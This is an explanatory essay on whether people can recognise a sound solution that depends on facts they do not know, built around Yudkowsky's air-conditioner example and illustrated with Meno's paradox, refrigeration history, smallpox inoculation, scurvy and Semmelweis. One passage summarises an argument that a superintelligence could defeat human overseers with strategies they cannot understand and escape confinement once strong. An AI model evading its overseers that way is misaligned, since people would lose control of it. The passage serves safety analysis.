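# Can people recognise a solution that depends on facts they do not know?

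## What does it mean to say that a solution could not be recognised?

People usually have some idea whether a proposed solution to their problem would work, based on what they already know about the world. If the solution depends on facts they have never learned, they can misjudge it even when it is sound and completely described. Philosophers have puzzled over a related difficulty since Plato. More recently, people who study advanced artificial intelligence have discussed this kind of misjudgement, because a system that knows more than its users may propose things they cannot assess.

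The best-known modern version comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, who set it out on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. LessWrong, a discussion forum, now hosts the text. Yudkowsky imagines somebody in the tenth century who wants a cooler house. This person would understand the problem and might offer clever answers, such as building somewhere with cooler weather or diverting a stream through the living room. The air conditioner, which moves heat out of a room by compressing a fluid and letting it expand, would be out of reach because it relies on physical laws that nobody knew then. Even somebody who happened to imagine the exact blueprint would not expect it to cool anything until he had learned, among other things, how pressure relates to temperature and how electricity can drive a compressor.

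Yudkowsky claims that people who lack the background facts can't recognise some good solutions in advance from a bare description. A solution's background facts are the facts a person would need to know to see why it works. A bare description is an accurate blueprint, plan or recipe that comes with no explanation or demonstration. Recognising a solution in advance means judging correctly, before anyone tries it, that it would probably work.

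### The definition, and a weaker claim that resembles it

Yudkowsky calls an agent "strongly uncontainable" if it can conceive strategies that pass through "causal domains you can't currently model" and has options that let it carry them out. It may therefore act on good solutions to which you would not assign "high expected efficacy", even if you knew the exact strategy, unless you learned more background facts.

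Both halves of the definition matter. A modern engineer stranded in the tenth century, with no electricity or machine shop, could conceive of an air conditioner but would have no way to produce one. The definition also doesn't require superior intelligence. People in the tenth and twentieth centuries belonged to the same species, and the difference Yudkowsky relies on is what they knew. Strong uncontainability is also relative to an observer and a domain. No opponent has it in tic-tac-toe, where an ordinary person can learn perfect play, as long as the game is confined to the board.

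The revision history at LessWrong shows that the later text added the phrase "even being told the exact strategy" and changed "expected value" to "expected efficacy". The second change removes an ambiguity. A tenth-century abbot might believe that an air conditioner would work but value it little because he disapproves of comfort. That would be a disagreement about what is worth having, whereas the claim concerns only whether the observer expects the solution to work.

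Another revision seems to me a step backwards. In the earlier draft, the twentieth century was strongly uncontainable relative to the tenth "on the problem of home cooling". The later draft drops that restriction, but a single example about cooling supports only the restricted claim. Yudkowsky also suggests that, given the full power of modern science and technology, most real-world problems "arguably" have best solutions that "couldn't be verified" in the tenth century. But people can verify a solution by observing it in use, even if they couldn't have recognised it in advance. A tenth-century householder with a running air conditioner could verify a good deal by feeling the cool air.

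Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, a catalogue of the traits that might make an AI system powerful enough to need special safety measures, distinguishes two forms of cognitive uncontainability. In the weaker form, we cannot effectively imagine or search the agent's options, so it may do things we did not think of. In the strong form, we do not know all the rules of the domain, so we might not recognise the agent's solution even if we heard about it beforehand. One consequence of the strong form, Yudkowsky argues, is that we can't readily put a low ceiling on how well the agent might do. He asks the reader to imagine people in the tenth century trying to work out the limits of twentieth-century technology from their own understanding of the world.

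Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that defeated the world champion in 1997, illustrates the weaker claim. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* argues that anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making the same moves, so a weaker player cannot predict all of its moves. Yet its opponents knew every rule of chess that its play depended on. A system that is less competent than a human overall can also surprise people by searching a part of the domain that they handle badly.

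Chess also shows, though, that the two claims do not quite cover every case. A beginner shown a grandmaster's best move may well think it a blunder. He knows every rule, so he is not missing any background fact, but he cannot calculate far enough ahead. Strong uncontainability, as Yudkowsky defines it, concerns missing facts. People also often fail to work out the consequences of facts they already have, and that failure needs a different remedy.

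Writers do not always distinguish these senses. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy uses "cognitive uncontainability" as another name for the unpredictability of AI, meaning our inability to predict precisely and consistently what a system will do. His use of the term does not necessarily imply that people would be unable to recognise a solution, as in the air conditioner example.

### What the observer does not get

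Yudkowsky tells the story in several versions, and the differences affect what the example can support. In the Arbital version, the observer lives in the eleventh century and looks at a sketch, and the text explicitly says that nobody runs the air conditioner for him or explains how it works. It is easy to leave out these two conditions when retelling the story. Without them, the claim becomes that medieval people could not have come to accept an air conditioner at all, which is much stronger and much less plausible. The example is compatible with the observer changing his mind after an hour in a cool room or a month of lessons.

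I think the example also requires the householder to judge the design by its contents alone. The tenth-century version meets this condition by accident, because he imagines the blueprint at random and so it comes from nobody. In the eleventh-century version "you" show him the sketch, and a sensible person would take that into account. If the visitor arrived in a flying machine and has already cured the village's fevers, the householder has good reason to think the design does what the visitor says, even if he doesn't understand the pipes.

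*AGI ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), posted on LessWrong in June 2022, uses the air conditioner example again, this time to define "magic" in point 36 of its list of dangers. The observer now lives in the thirteenth century. Even if someone correctly shows him the design in advance, he can't understand from it "why the air comes out cold", because the design exploits regularities of the world that he doesn't know. The edition published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has the same wording.

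On Arbital the observer did not expect the machine to work, whereas here he does not understand why it works. Expectation and understanding often go together, but a person can have either without the other. Most people who buy an air conditioner today expect cold air from it but could not say where the cold comes from. In *AGI Ruin* the unfamiliar territory is the human mind, which Yudkowsky describes as poorly understood and prone to optical illusions, hypnosis and other oddities. He concludes that a superintelligence could defeat people by strategies whose success they would not understand even after seeing them, and that confining an AI behind human operators can work only while the AI is relatively weak. (Points 28 to 30 of the same essay make a related argument about checking an AI's plans.) The "magic" version is therefore about an opponent. The Arbital version fits an adviser equally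 well, and it is the one that bears on whether people can recognise a solution to their own problem.

According to Quirk's review, *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares gives a similar example, in which someone teaches an ancient blacksmith to build a refrigerator. Once the smith gets it running, he can put his hand inside and feel the cold, which the man with the sketch cannot do.

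### Recognition as a change in probability

"High expected efficacy" is already the language of probability, and it helps to write the claim out that way. Let K stand for everything the observer knows, B for the background facts he lacks, and "works" for the event that the device, once built and powered, cools the house. The claim is then that

P(works | design, K) is low, while P(works | design, K and B) is high.

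The link between the two is the probability that the observer gives to B itself:

P(works | design, K) = P(B | design, K) × P(works | design, K and B) + P(not B | design, K) × P(works | design, K and not B)

Some invented numbers show how this behaves. Say the observer gives a 1% chance to the world having the regularities that the design needs. If it has them, the device works with probability 95%; if it hasn't, there is still a 0.1% chance that it works for some other reason. The sum is 0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 1%. Convince him of B and the figure jumps to 95%. (A real tenth-century householder would hold no opinion about B, never having thought of it. The 1% is our bookkeeping for how he would treat a strange contraption.)

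These numbers also explain why he would pass over the design. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a working air conditioner would cool the house by ten degrees, and that diverting the stream has a 90% chance of cooling it by two. His expected cooling is about a tenth of a degree from the blueprint and 1.8 degrees from the stream, so he digs the channel. If he knew B, his expected cooling from the blueprint would be 9.5 degrees.

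He is not mistaken to dig, because most odd contraptions do nothing and someone with his knowledge ought to give this one a low probability of working. Telling him to reason more carefully won't help much, because he lacks information. "Could not be recognised" is shorthand for a wide gap between the two probabilities, so it is a matter of degree. The gap can be narrower for other designs or for observers who know a little more.

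Recognising a solution also requires rating it well above a broken alternative, not just giving it a high probability. Suppose a credulous householder gives every blueprint a 95% chance of working. He is right about the air conditioner, but he would give the same chance to a drawing in which one valve faces the wrong way and the machine does nothing. With K alone, he can't tell the two designs apart. This matters for any adviser whose proposals are sometimes bad, because the listener needs a way to sort the good ones from the bad.

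A person can also hear B without believing it. If a stranger recites the law relating pressure and temperature and the householder gives it a 30% chance of being true, his estimate for the device rises only to about 29%. The definition of strong uncontainability refers to "being told" the further facts and does not address whether the person believes them.

### Four ways to fall short, and four ways round

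The phrase "they would never have recognised it" can cover four different failures.

The weaker claim above is that a person fails to think of a solution but recognises it on hearing it. For example, somebody who never thought of diverting the stream will accept the idea at once when a neighbour mentions it.

A person may fail to recognise the solution when given only a description of it. This is what happens to the householder with the blueprint, and it is the kind of failure Yudkowsky's claim is about.

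Failing to recognise the solution after a trial is harder to picture in this example, because a cold room is easy to notice, but it can still happen over a short period. Say the householder starts out thinking there is a 1% chance that the machine works, and then gets one hour of cold air. A working machine would produce that hour 95% of the time; if the machine didn't work, a trick such as hidden ice would produce it 1% of the time. (These figures are also invented.) By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, he should now think it about as likely as not that the machine works. A second cold hour on another day, after he has searched the house for ice, raises the probability to about 99%. Where results come slowly or have many possible causes, as with a remedy for an illness that often passes by itself, a person could try a sound solution and remain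 in doubt for years.

Finally, a person may fail to understand the solution even after a patient explanation. The LessWrong page lists as an open question about superintelligence whether there would be things that nobody could explain to us even after we had seen them, and illustrates this with a chimpanzee in front of an air conditioner. Yudkowsky excludes the trivial sense in which people could understand by simulating another mind that understood, step by step with pen and paper. The householder is in a much better position than the chimpanzee, since Yudkowsky's account assumes that the facts about pressure and electricity would change the householder's expectations.

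Somebody who holds only a bare description can recognise a solution in broadly four ways. The first is trial, or the outcome test, in which they build the thing and see whether it produces the wanted result. This gives them evidence that the device works but doesn't give them B. The second is explanation, which supplies B itself, to the extent that the listener comes to believe it. The third is a formal check, which avoids the need for B by turning the question into one they can settle using K. Anyone who can multiply can confirm that 53 × 79 makes 4,187 without knowing how somebody found those factors. It is hard to see how a formal check would help with the blueprint, since checking a cooling machine on paper requires the very laws that the householder doesn't know. The fourth is to rely on somebody who does know, in which case the evidence is about the adviser and the householder may understand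 the design no better than before.

### Meno's paradox

The older form of the puzzle is in Plato's dialogue *Meno*, from the early fourth century BC. Socrates says he does not know what virtue is and suggests that he and Meno look for it together. Meno asks how Socrates will look for something when he has no idea what it is, and how, if he found it, he would know that it was the thing he had not known. Socrates restates this as a dilemma. Nobody searches for what he already knows, because he has it, and nobody can search for what he doesn't know, because he can't tell what to look for.

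Meno's second question is close to the modern claim. In both, a person can come across the right answer and fail to recognise it because they lack the knowledge needed to tell that it is right. Socrates replies that the soul already has this knowledge and that learning is a kind of remembering. As evidence, he uses questions and a diagram to lead an uneducated slave boy to see that a square drawn on the diagonal of another square has twice the area of that square.

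The boy's success is limited evidence of what the householder could do, because the boy can confirm each step from the figure and from what he already understands about counting and shape. But how a fluid behaves under pressure is a fact about the world, and someone must have observed it before any questioner could draw it out of the boy.

The householder is better placed than Meno in another respect. Meno's seekers do not know what they are seeking, so they have no standard to judge a candidate by. The householder wants a cool house and would recognise one if he stood in it. He can't see how the drawing is connected to a cool house, but he could find out by building what it shows if he had the parts and the power to run them.

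## Would a medieval observer fail to recognise an air conditioner?

The householder's drawing shows a pump, two coils of pipe joined into a closed loop, a narrow section of pipe, and a liquid sealed inside. A modern engineer expects one of the coils to turn cold, but the householder doesn't. Following the liquid round the loop helps show what knowledge he lacks.

### How the machine makes cold

A liquid needs heat to turn into vapour, and it takes that heat from whatever it touches, which is why wet skin feels cold in a breeze. An air conditioner lets a liquid evaporate in a coil indoors, moves the vapour to a coil outdoors, turns it back into liquid there and returns it to the indoor coil. This is possible because a fluid's boiling point depends on its pressure. Engineers call this the vapour-compression cycle, and the fluid the refrigerant.

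R-134a, a refrigerant common in car air conditioners and refrigerators in recent decades, boils at −26 °C in the open air. On a hot day it might go through the following steps. The figures are approximate, and one bar is roughly atmospheric pressure.

1. Compression: vapour enters the pump at 3.5 bar and 5 °C, and leaves it at 11.6 bar and somewhere between 50 and 60 °C. This step depends on the fact that squeezing a gas heats it.
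2. Condensation: the hot vapour flows through the outdoor coil. At 11.6 bar, R-134a turns to liquid at 45 °C, so even summer air at 35 °C is cool enough to condense it. This works because a higher pressure raises the boiling point, and because vapour gives up heat when it becomes liquid.
3. Expansion: the liquid passes through the constriction and its pressure falls back to 3.5 bar, where its boiling point is only 5 °C. Nearly a third of it boils at once. The heat for that boiling comes out of the fluid itself, which drops to 5 °C.
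4. Evaporation: the cold fluid flows through the indoor coil, and the warm air of the room boils away the liquid that is left. This depends on latent heat, the heat that a substance absorbs in turning from liquid to vapour without getting any warmer. For R-134a at 5 °C it is about 195 kilojoules per kilogram, enough to warm the same liquid by well over a hundred degrees.

In an ideal machine working between these pressures, each kilogram of refrigerant takes about 138 kilojoules from the room, the pump adds 23, and all 161 leave through the outdoor coil. Because the machine gives out more heat than it takes in, it would warm the householder's hall if he put the whole thing inside.

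### What somebody could have known around the year 1000

Suppose the drawing reaches the best-informed observer of the time, a learned engineer in Baghdad or Isfahan. He would know a good deal about keeping cool. Porous clay jars sweat and keep the water inside them cold. Wealthy households in Baghdad hung wet cloth in the breeze, and wind towers on Persian roofs directed moving air down into the rooms. People also stored winter ice in pits and thick-walled buildings. *The Father of Modern Refrigeration* (Howe, 1908) describes camel caravans that carried compressed snow long distances from the mountains to cool rich men's wine.

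Much of the machinery would look familiar too. Piston pumps with valves dated back to Alexandria in the third century BC, and smiths used bellows. In the ninth century the Banu Musa, three brothers in Baghdad, described many valves and siphons in a book of ingenious devices. Distillers boiled a liquid and collected it again from a cooler vessel.

A medieval observer would already know that evaporation cools things and that vapour can become liquid again. But he wouldn't know that pressure changes the temperature at which either happens, so his correct knowledge of stills would make the design look backwards. In a still, the fire makes the vapour and a cool surface turns it back into liquid. In the drawing of the air conditioner, the vapour has to turn to liquid outdoors in the summer heat, and the liquid has to boil in a room cool enough to sleep in.

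He would also lack any measure of latent heat, so he couldn't work out how a few pounds of liquid might cool a whole room. He would have no suitable refrigerant either. Water can do the job, but it boils at 5 °C only if a pump keeps the pressure below a hundredth of atmospheric pressure, which no pump of his time could do. Inventors used ether in the early machines, but it is made from strong alcohol and sulphuric acid, and European chemists did not describe how to make it until the sixteenth century.

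The observer does not need to know how the electric motor works to predict that an air conditioner will produce cold air, because anything that turns a shaft can drive the compressor. In the version on LessWrong, Yudkowsky does count electricity among the facts that the observer would need to learn. A labourer turning a crank can keep up about 75 watts. If the machine moves three units of heat for each unit of work, he would remove about 225 watts of heat from the room. His own body gives off more than that while he works, so he would have to stand outside for the room to cool. With a small waterwheel supplying two kilowatts, the machine would remove six kilowatts of heat.

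### When the missing facts arrived

William Cullen, a Scottish physician and chemist, used a pump to draw a partial vacuum over a container of ether in 1756, and the ether boiled and absorbed heat from the air around it, according to *The Big Chill* from Britain's Institution of Mechanical Engineers. Smithsonian Magazine's *Chilly Reception* gives the date as 1755 and adds that he made ice. Cullen had shown that low pressure makes a liquid boil without a fire and that the boiling chills its surroundings, but he had no way to collect the vapour and reuse it.

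His former student Joseph Black worked out latent heat in the early 1760s and taught it in his lectures at Glasgow. James Watt, who knew Black and repaired instruments for the university, soon measured how the boiling point of water changes with pressure. By about 1770, a few people in Glasgow probably knew every physical fact that the drawing depends on.

The earliest firm date for when someone could have recognised the refrigeration cycle is 1805. *A Brief History of Refrigeration* (International Institute of Refrigeration, 2022) reports that Oliver Evans, an American engineer, described the whole cycle that year. His description included a piston pump that lowers the boiling point of water or ether until the cooling makes ice, and a compression stroke and condenser that release the heat before the cycle restarts, according to Sharpgiving's *Oliver Evans*. Anyone who could devise the cycle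 from what he knew could also have recognised it in someone else's drawing, so a competent reader could have done so by 1805 at the latest. A good student of Black's could probably have done it thirty years earlier, though nobody tested this. Both dates are about eight centuries after the observer of the year 1000.

That date applies to a drawing with ether in the pipes. A reader in 1805 who found "R-134a" written on the plan would have been stuck, because nobody had made the compound and he could not have worked out its boiling point from the name. If a note had given its boiling points at two pressures, he could have carried on, but the plan would then not have been quite a bare description.

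Working machines took longer to develop. In 1835 Jacob Perkins, an American living in England, patented one that ran on ether. IIR credits James Harrison, a Scottish emigrant to Australia, with the first compression machines to succeed on an industrial scale. The physics in the drawing was nearly a century old by 1857, when, according to a Smithsonian label reproduced by Museums Victoria, Harrison had two large machines built in England for a brewery and a paraffin works.

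### Dr Gorrie's ice machine

After Perkins and before Harrison, John Gorrie, a doctor in Apalachicola, Florida, wanted cool air for his fever patients. He first hung pans of ice from the ceiling. Ice was expensive and sometimes ran out, so he tried to make his own, and by 1844 he had a slow prototype that he cranked by hand (Sears, 2026, *The Big Freezy*).

Gorrie's machine used plain air. His 1851 patent, listed on Google Patents as *Improved process for the artificial production of ice*, describes the method. A pump compresses air to about an eighth or a tenth of its ordinary volume while a jet of cold water removes some of the heat. The air then runs through a coil in a tub of cold water, which removes the rest. Finally, the air expands against a piston, which helps drive the pump, and this expansion cools it enough to freeze water. IMechE says that Gorrie's system worked on the same principle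 as most refrigerators today. Both do compress a gas and remove its heat, but the air in Gorrie's machine never condensed into a liquid and boiled again, as the refrigerant in most modern refrigerators does.

Gorrie's patent described the heating of air under compression and its cooling on expansion as "a well-known law of nature", but many of his contemporaries still laughed at the invention. Sears reports that the *Bombay Times* dismissed it as a "cock-and-bull story", and that a writer in the *New York Globe* complained of a "crank" who thought he could make ice as well as God. The hostility was so intense that Gorrie began writing about his machine under a pen name. Financial History (2026) remarks that people who happily heated their homes with stoves thought making ice artificially was close to sacrilege. Gorrie's main backer died in 1851, the other investors left, and Gorrie died in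 debt four years later.

So a fact can be in print, and in the patent itself, without persuading the public that a machine built on it will work. The mockers quoted in these accounts were writing in newspapers, and there is no sign that they had ever studied gases. Some people who understood the physics took the idea seriously. According to Plank's *Entwicklung der Kaltluftmaschine*, a German history of the cold-air machine, Gorrie's contemporaries neither understood nor acknowledged his achievement, but two leading engineers in Britain soon examined the idea in detail, William Rankine in 1852 and William Siemens in 1857. Mental Floss also mentions some enthusiasm among scientists.

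The investors may also have had decent reasons to stay away. Gorrie blamed "defects of mechanical contrivance and unskilled workmanship" for the machine running unreliably after it was reassembled in New Orleans, and Plank judges that it was nowhere near profitable. Smithsonian Magazine calls it the first commercially available refrigeration machine, but Nagengast (1991), in *John Gorrie*, writes that nobody fully developed it or manufactured it commercially. Someone could accept that the machine made ice and still refuse to buy a share in it. Bad publicity may also have put investors off. Financial History states as fact that Frederic Tudor, the Boston merchant who dominated the natural ice trade, campaigned against Gorrie in the press, whereas Sears and Smithsonian Magazine report only that Gorrie suspected him of it.

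A better example of somebody who had the facts and still went wrong comes from rocketry. *Profiles of the Future* (Clarke, 1962) quotes a Professor Bickerton, who argued in 1926 that nobody could shoot a projectile to the moon. Bickerton calculated that each gram would need 15,180 calories to escape the Earth, whereas nitroglycerine, the most violent explosive he could name, held fewer than 1,500. He concluded that even with nothing to carry, the explosive had only a tenth of the energy it needed. But the fuel doesn't have to escape, because a rocket can burn many tons of it close to the ground and give the energy to a small payload. (Kerosene with liquid oxygen also holds more energy for its weight than nitroglycerine does.) Bickerton could do the physics, but he applied it to the fuel instead of the payload. An observer who has learned the background facts can still make this kind of mistake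 when he connects them to the design.

### The fewest facts that would do

To predict cold air from the drawing, the medieval engineer needs to accept only three facts: that a liquid takes heat from its surroundings as it evaporates, that pressure raises the temperature at which a fluid boils and condenses, and that the fluid in the pipe boils below room temperature at the low pressure and condenses above the outdoor temperature at the high pressure. He knows the first from his water jars. Once he accepts the other two, he can trace the loop and work out which coil gets cold.

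A visitor could use a strong glass flask to show the observer how pressure affects boiling. The visitor would boil water in the flask, take it off the fire, stop the neck tightly and pour cold water over the outside. The vapour inside would condense, the pressure would fall, and the water would start to boil again even as it cooled. Glassblowers of the period could have made the flask, though some would have cracked. The fact about the refrigerant is harder to show, because the visitor would have to bring the fluid or spend time teaching chemistry.

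Gorrie's kind of machine needs even less. If the observer believes that air heats up when squeezed and cools when it expands, ordinary experience with tubs of water will take him the rest of the way. For fast compression without losses, the temperature changes according to

T₂ = T₁ × (p₂ / p₁)^0.286

where T is the temperature in kelvin, counted from absolute zero, and p is the pressure. Doubling the pressure of air at 30 °C heats it to about 96 °C. If cold water then brings it back to 30 °C while it is still under pressure, letting it expand to its original pressure takes it down to about −25 °C. A leaky pump with leather seals would do much worse, but it wouldn't have to do nearly so well to make a convincing difference.

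A medieval observer could see that compressing air heats it by using a fire piston, a close-fitting rod in a narrow tube closed at one end. A hard blow on the rod heats the trapped air enough to light tinder. People in Southeast Asia made fire pistons from wood, bamboo and horn, so a medieval craftsman had the materials. Showing by hand that air cools as it expands is harder, because moving air feels cool on the skin anyway and the observer had no thermometer, but frost on the outlet would settle the question.

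### Clarke's two classes of machine

Arthur C. Clarke, the British science-fiction writer, distinguished machines that great thinkers of the past would have understood from machines "utterly baffling to the finest minds of antiquity". He imagined showing a diesel engine, a car, a steam turbine and a helicopter to Benjamin Franklin, Galileo, Leonardo da Vinci and Archimedes. He thought the workmanship would astonish them, but that they would all understand how the machines worked without difficulty, at least if they avoided the electrical systems.

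The 1962 text of Clarke's *Hazards of Prophecy* lists a television set, an electronic computer, a nuclear reactor and a radar installation among the inventions that would baffle people from earlier times. The 1999 edition replaces the television with a video recorder. Clarke insisted that a person born before the twentieth century, however clever, would be baffled because they lacked the "mental framework" for things like electron beams and atomic fission, not because the machines were complex.

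Clarke offered this as a thought experiment, without evidence of how such people would respond, and one of his own examples fits it poorly. A diesel engine lights its fuel without a spark plug, by compressing air until it is hot enough. Gorrie's machine uses the same link between pressure and temperature for cooling. If Archimedes could follow a diesel engine, he could probably follow an air conditioner after much the same lesson, and if he couldn't follow the engine, Clarke drew his line in the wrong place. The air conditioner seems to belong near that line, since it is a machine of pumps and pipes that relies on one or two unfamiliar facts.

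Clarke's account of the atomic bomb is a stronger example than the air conditioner. In it, a scientist of the 1890s is told that two pieces of uranium 235 do nothing when held apart, but release as much energy as ten thousand tons of burning coal when brought together suddenly. Clarke thought the scientist would call this magic and could explain exactly why it was nonsense, since the energy is more than a million times what the most powerful chemical reaction gives. Like the medieval engineer with his still, he would be reasoning well from what he knew. But a flask or fire piston would not be enough to show him his mistake, because a demonstration would require separated uranium, which nobody could produce until the 1940s.

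### A machine that runs

Observers who saw artificial cold in operation had much less trouble recognising it than an observer with only a drawing, though few of them can have known why it worked. According to Sears, a *Times-Picayune* reporter visited a test plant in New Orleans in July 1864 and wrote that it had made real ice with the thermometer at 93 °F (34 °C) in the shade. When frozen meat from Australia and New Zealand reached Britain in the early 1880s, journalists hit it to hear the sound, and one thought the carcasses rang like an empty barrel, according to The Appendix's *Flesh Made Wood*, a history of early refrigeration. By 1870, Scientific American's *The Vacuum Method Of Making Ice* had described another machine that made cold by expanding air, built by the German engineer Franz Windhausen, without any hint of scandal. It reported that the machine made 100 to 1,000 pounds of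 ice an hour at a cost of twopence to fivepence per hundred pounds.

Seeing only the product can leave doubt about how it was made. Smithsonian Magazine retells a story about a party in Apalachicola on Bastille Day 1847 (other accounts say 1850), where waiters brought out champagne on ice after the town's supply had run out. A guest might reasonably have guessed that a ship had come in from the North, and until somebody ruled that out, the ice didn't prove that Gorrie's ice machine worked. A householder sitting beside a running air conditioner has better evidence, because he can look for hidden ice, stop the pump, feel the room warm up and start it again.

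The Arbital version of the example holds because the observer sees only a sketch of the machine, which nobody runs or explains to him. A medieval engineer had no good reason to expect the design to produce cold air, and some good reasons to expect that it would not. The claim does not extend to a working machine, because he could have recognised within an afternoon that it would cool his house.

The machine has to work, though, and a first attempt at a sound design often doesn't. Gosney records in *James Harrison and the birth of mechanical refrigeration* that Harrison's first ether machine, built in Geelong, failed. Harrison had reason to try again, and he had a successful machine running in London in 1857. A medieval engineer who built the machine from the drawing, with leaking joints and the wrong fluid, would have felt no cold and taken that as proof that he had been right to doubt the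 sketch.

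## Can people tell that something works without knowing why?

The engineer with the leaking machine drew the wrong conclusion from a real trial. Trials can also mislead in the other direction. A man with a cold who takes a worthless powder and then feels better will probably credit the powder. Still, people have relied on trials for most of history, often very successfully. For example, bakers used yeast for thousands of years before anyone knew it was alive.

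Such a trial, or outcome test, works best when the result is easy to see and comes soon enough for people to connect it with what they did. The result must also be one that probably would not have happened without the solution. And people must be able to survive a failure so that they can try something better. Running an air conditioner meets all these conditions, since the room soon feels cooler, it probably would not have cooled otherwise, and a failure only leaves the householder hot.

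### Smallpox in Boston, 1721

In April 1721 a ship from the West Indies brought smallpox to Boston, a town of about 11,000 people. Cotton Mather, a Puritan minister, already knew of a possible defence. Onesimus, a West African man whom Mather held in slavery, had told him years earlier that people in his homeland put matter from a smallpox sore into a cut in the skin. The patient usually had a mild case and never caught the disease again. Onesimus had been through this himself and showed Mather the scar. Mather later read a similar report from Constantinople in the journal of London's Royal Society.

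Mather wrote to Boston's doctors in June, and only Zabdiel Boylston agreed to try the method. He started with his own six-year-old son and two people enslaved in his household, a man named Jack and Jack's small boy. All three recovered. By the end of the epidemic Boylston had inoculated 242 people, of whom six died, or 2.5%. Of the 5,889 people who caught smallpox in the ordinary way, 844 died, or 14.3%. (Accounts differ by a few cases.)

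If Boylston's patients had died at the same rate as other people with smallpox, he would have lost about 35 of them. At that rate, the chance of six or fewer deaths would have been less than one in a billion.

But there are other explanations besides luck, because people were not chosen at random to be inoculated. The volunteers were probably richer and better fed than most of the town's smallpox victims, and they had a doctor at the bedside from the first day. Few were infants, who died of smallpox more often than older children did. Some may have been immune after a mild case in the previous epidemic, in 1702. Families may also not have reported the mildest natural cases, which would make natural smallpox look deadlier than it was. Even if all this together halved the risk for Boylston's patients, we would still expect about 17 of them to have died.

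The two death rates also aren't quite enough to show whether a healthy Bostonian should have been inoculated, because inoculation was certain to give him smallpox, whereas he might never catch it if he refused. On these figures, inoculation was safer only if his chance of catching smallpox was above 2.5 ÷ 14.3, or about 17%. In 1721 more than half the town caught it, and the chance was higher still for anyone who had not had it before. In a year without an epidemic, it would have been sensible to refuse.

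Boylston's figures also leave out people who caught smallpox from someone he had inoculated. They could get the disease in its full strength, and any who died would be counted as deaths from natural smallpox. William Douglass, the only doctor in town with a medical degree, attacked inoculation partly on these grounds. Some opposition was violent. In November somebody threw a lit grenade into Mather's house, but it failed to explode.

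Nobody in Boston knew what caused smallpox or how people become immune to it. Even now, explanations of why infection through the skin is milder are partly conjecture. Boylston could still tell that inoculation worked because the disease was unmistakable, it killed or spared people within weeks, and the epidemic supplied thousands of untreated cases for comparison. His failures were terrible for six families, but the town survived them and could learn from his other cases.

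### How the navy found a cure for scurvy and lost it

Scurvy rots the gums, reopens old wounds and eventually kills. In the eighteenth century it killed more British sailors than battle did. In 1747 James Lind, a surgeon on HMS *Salisbury*, chose twelve sailors with similar cases, fed them the same diet, and gave each pair a different remedy. The remedies were cider, dilute sulphuric acid, vinegar, seawater, a paste containing garlic and mustard seed, and two oranges and a lemon a day. The fruit ran out after six days. By then one of the men eating it was fit for duty, and the other was well enough to nurse the rest. The cider drinkers improved a little.

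Lind had good evidence for such a small trial. If two of the twelve patients had been about to recover quickly whatever he gave them, the chance that both would be the two eating fruit was 1 in 66. The chance that they would share any remedy was 1 in 11.

Lind interpreted this result through his theory of the disease. He thought that damp sea air blocked the sweat that carried waste out of the body, so in his 1753 treatise he treated citrus as one useful measure among several. He also recommended boiling the juice down to a syrup that would keep on long voyages. The syrup was very sour, so this was reasonable if sourness was what mattered. But citrus cures scurvy because it contains vitamin C, and heating and storage destroyed much of the vitamin. Sailors who took the syrup did badly, and some doctors concluded that citrus was overrated. The navy did not begin issuing lemon juice generally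 until 1795, after a ship had made a 23-week voyage to India with a daily ration of juice and no serious outbreak.

Scurvy then almost disappeared from the fleet. In the 1860s the navy replaced Mediterranean lemons with limes from the West Indies, which British planters could supply. Doctors commonly believed that the acid prevented scurvy, and limes are at least as sour as lemons. But the lime juice was only about a quarter as effective as lemon juice. Hardly anyone noticed, because steamships now finished most voyages before scurvy had time to appear, so the juice seemed to keep working.

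Polar explorers spent many months without fresh food, so they needed something else to prevent scurvy. The British Arctic expedition of 1875–76 carried lime juice but still got scurvy, and some doctors began to doubt that the juice had ever worked. The sledging parties suffered worst, but they had mostly left their juice on the ship. By the end of the century, many experts blamed poisons from bacteria in badly tinned meat. Robert Falcon Scott's men inspected their tins carefully in Antarctica and got scurvy anyway in 1902. Fresh seal meat cured them because it contains some vitamin C, but the tainted-meat theory also predicted that cure.

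Lind's trial could show that lemons worked, but not which property of a lemon the navy had to preserve when it changed the fruit or the packaging. Before 1907, doctors did not know that one particular substance prevents scurvy, that heat and air destroy it, or that two equally sour fruits can contain very different amounts of it. That year, two Norwegian researchers, Axel Holst and Theodor Frølich, produced scurvy in guinea pigs, which gave scientists a quick way to test foods.

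Plato says near the end of the *Meno* that a traveller with a correct opinion about the road to Larissa, a city in northern Greece, will arrive there just as surely as one who knows the way. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* accepts that people can copy a technique successfully without knowing why it works, as long as the situation stays the same. When the original materials run out or an old tool has to do a new job, as when the navy changed its fruit, people need to know which parts of the technique matter.

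### Semmelweis's figures

The Vienna General Hospital had two maternity clinics, which admitted women on alternate days. Doctors and medical students worked in the first, and midwives worked in the second. Women in the first clinic died far more often, mostly of childbed fever, and some begged not to go there.

Ignaz Semmelweis, a Hungarian doctor, became an assistant in the first clinic in 1846. In March 1847 a colleague died after a student's knife cut him during an autopsy, and his body showed the same damage as the bodies of women who had died in the clinic. Semmelweis concluded that doctors were carrying something on their hands from the corpses to the patients. In mid-May he made everyone wash their hands in a chlorine solution before examining a patient. The clinic's death rate fell from 18.3% in April to 2.2% in June.

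| Years | First clinic (doctors) | Second clinic (midwives) |
|---|---|---|
| 1841–46 | 1,989 deaths in 20,042 births (9.9%) | 691 deaths in 17,791 births (3.9%) |
| 1848 | 45 deaths in 3,556 births (1.3%) | 43 deaths in 3,319 births (1.3%) |

This was better evidence than Boylston's. Which clinic a woman entered depended on the day of the week, so the two groups should have been much alike, and the numbers were large. Yet most leading doctors rejected the conclusion, and in 1849 the hospital declined to renew Semmelweis's post.

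Doctors did not know that childbed fever comes from living microbes, which multiply. To them, the theory meant that an invisible smear on a clean-looking hand could kill a healthy woman, and the Danish obstetrician Carl Levy objected that the dose was absurdly small. Doctors already attributed the fever to many causes, including bad air, the weather and fear. The clinic's death rate had also risen and fallen many times before, so a sceptic could treat the latest drop as another fluctuation.

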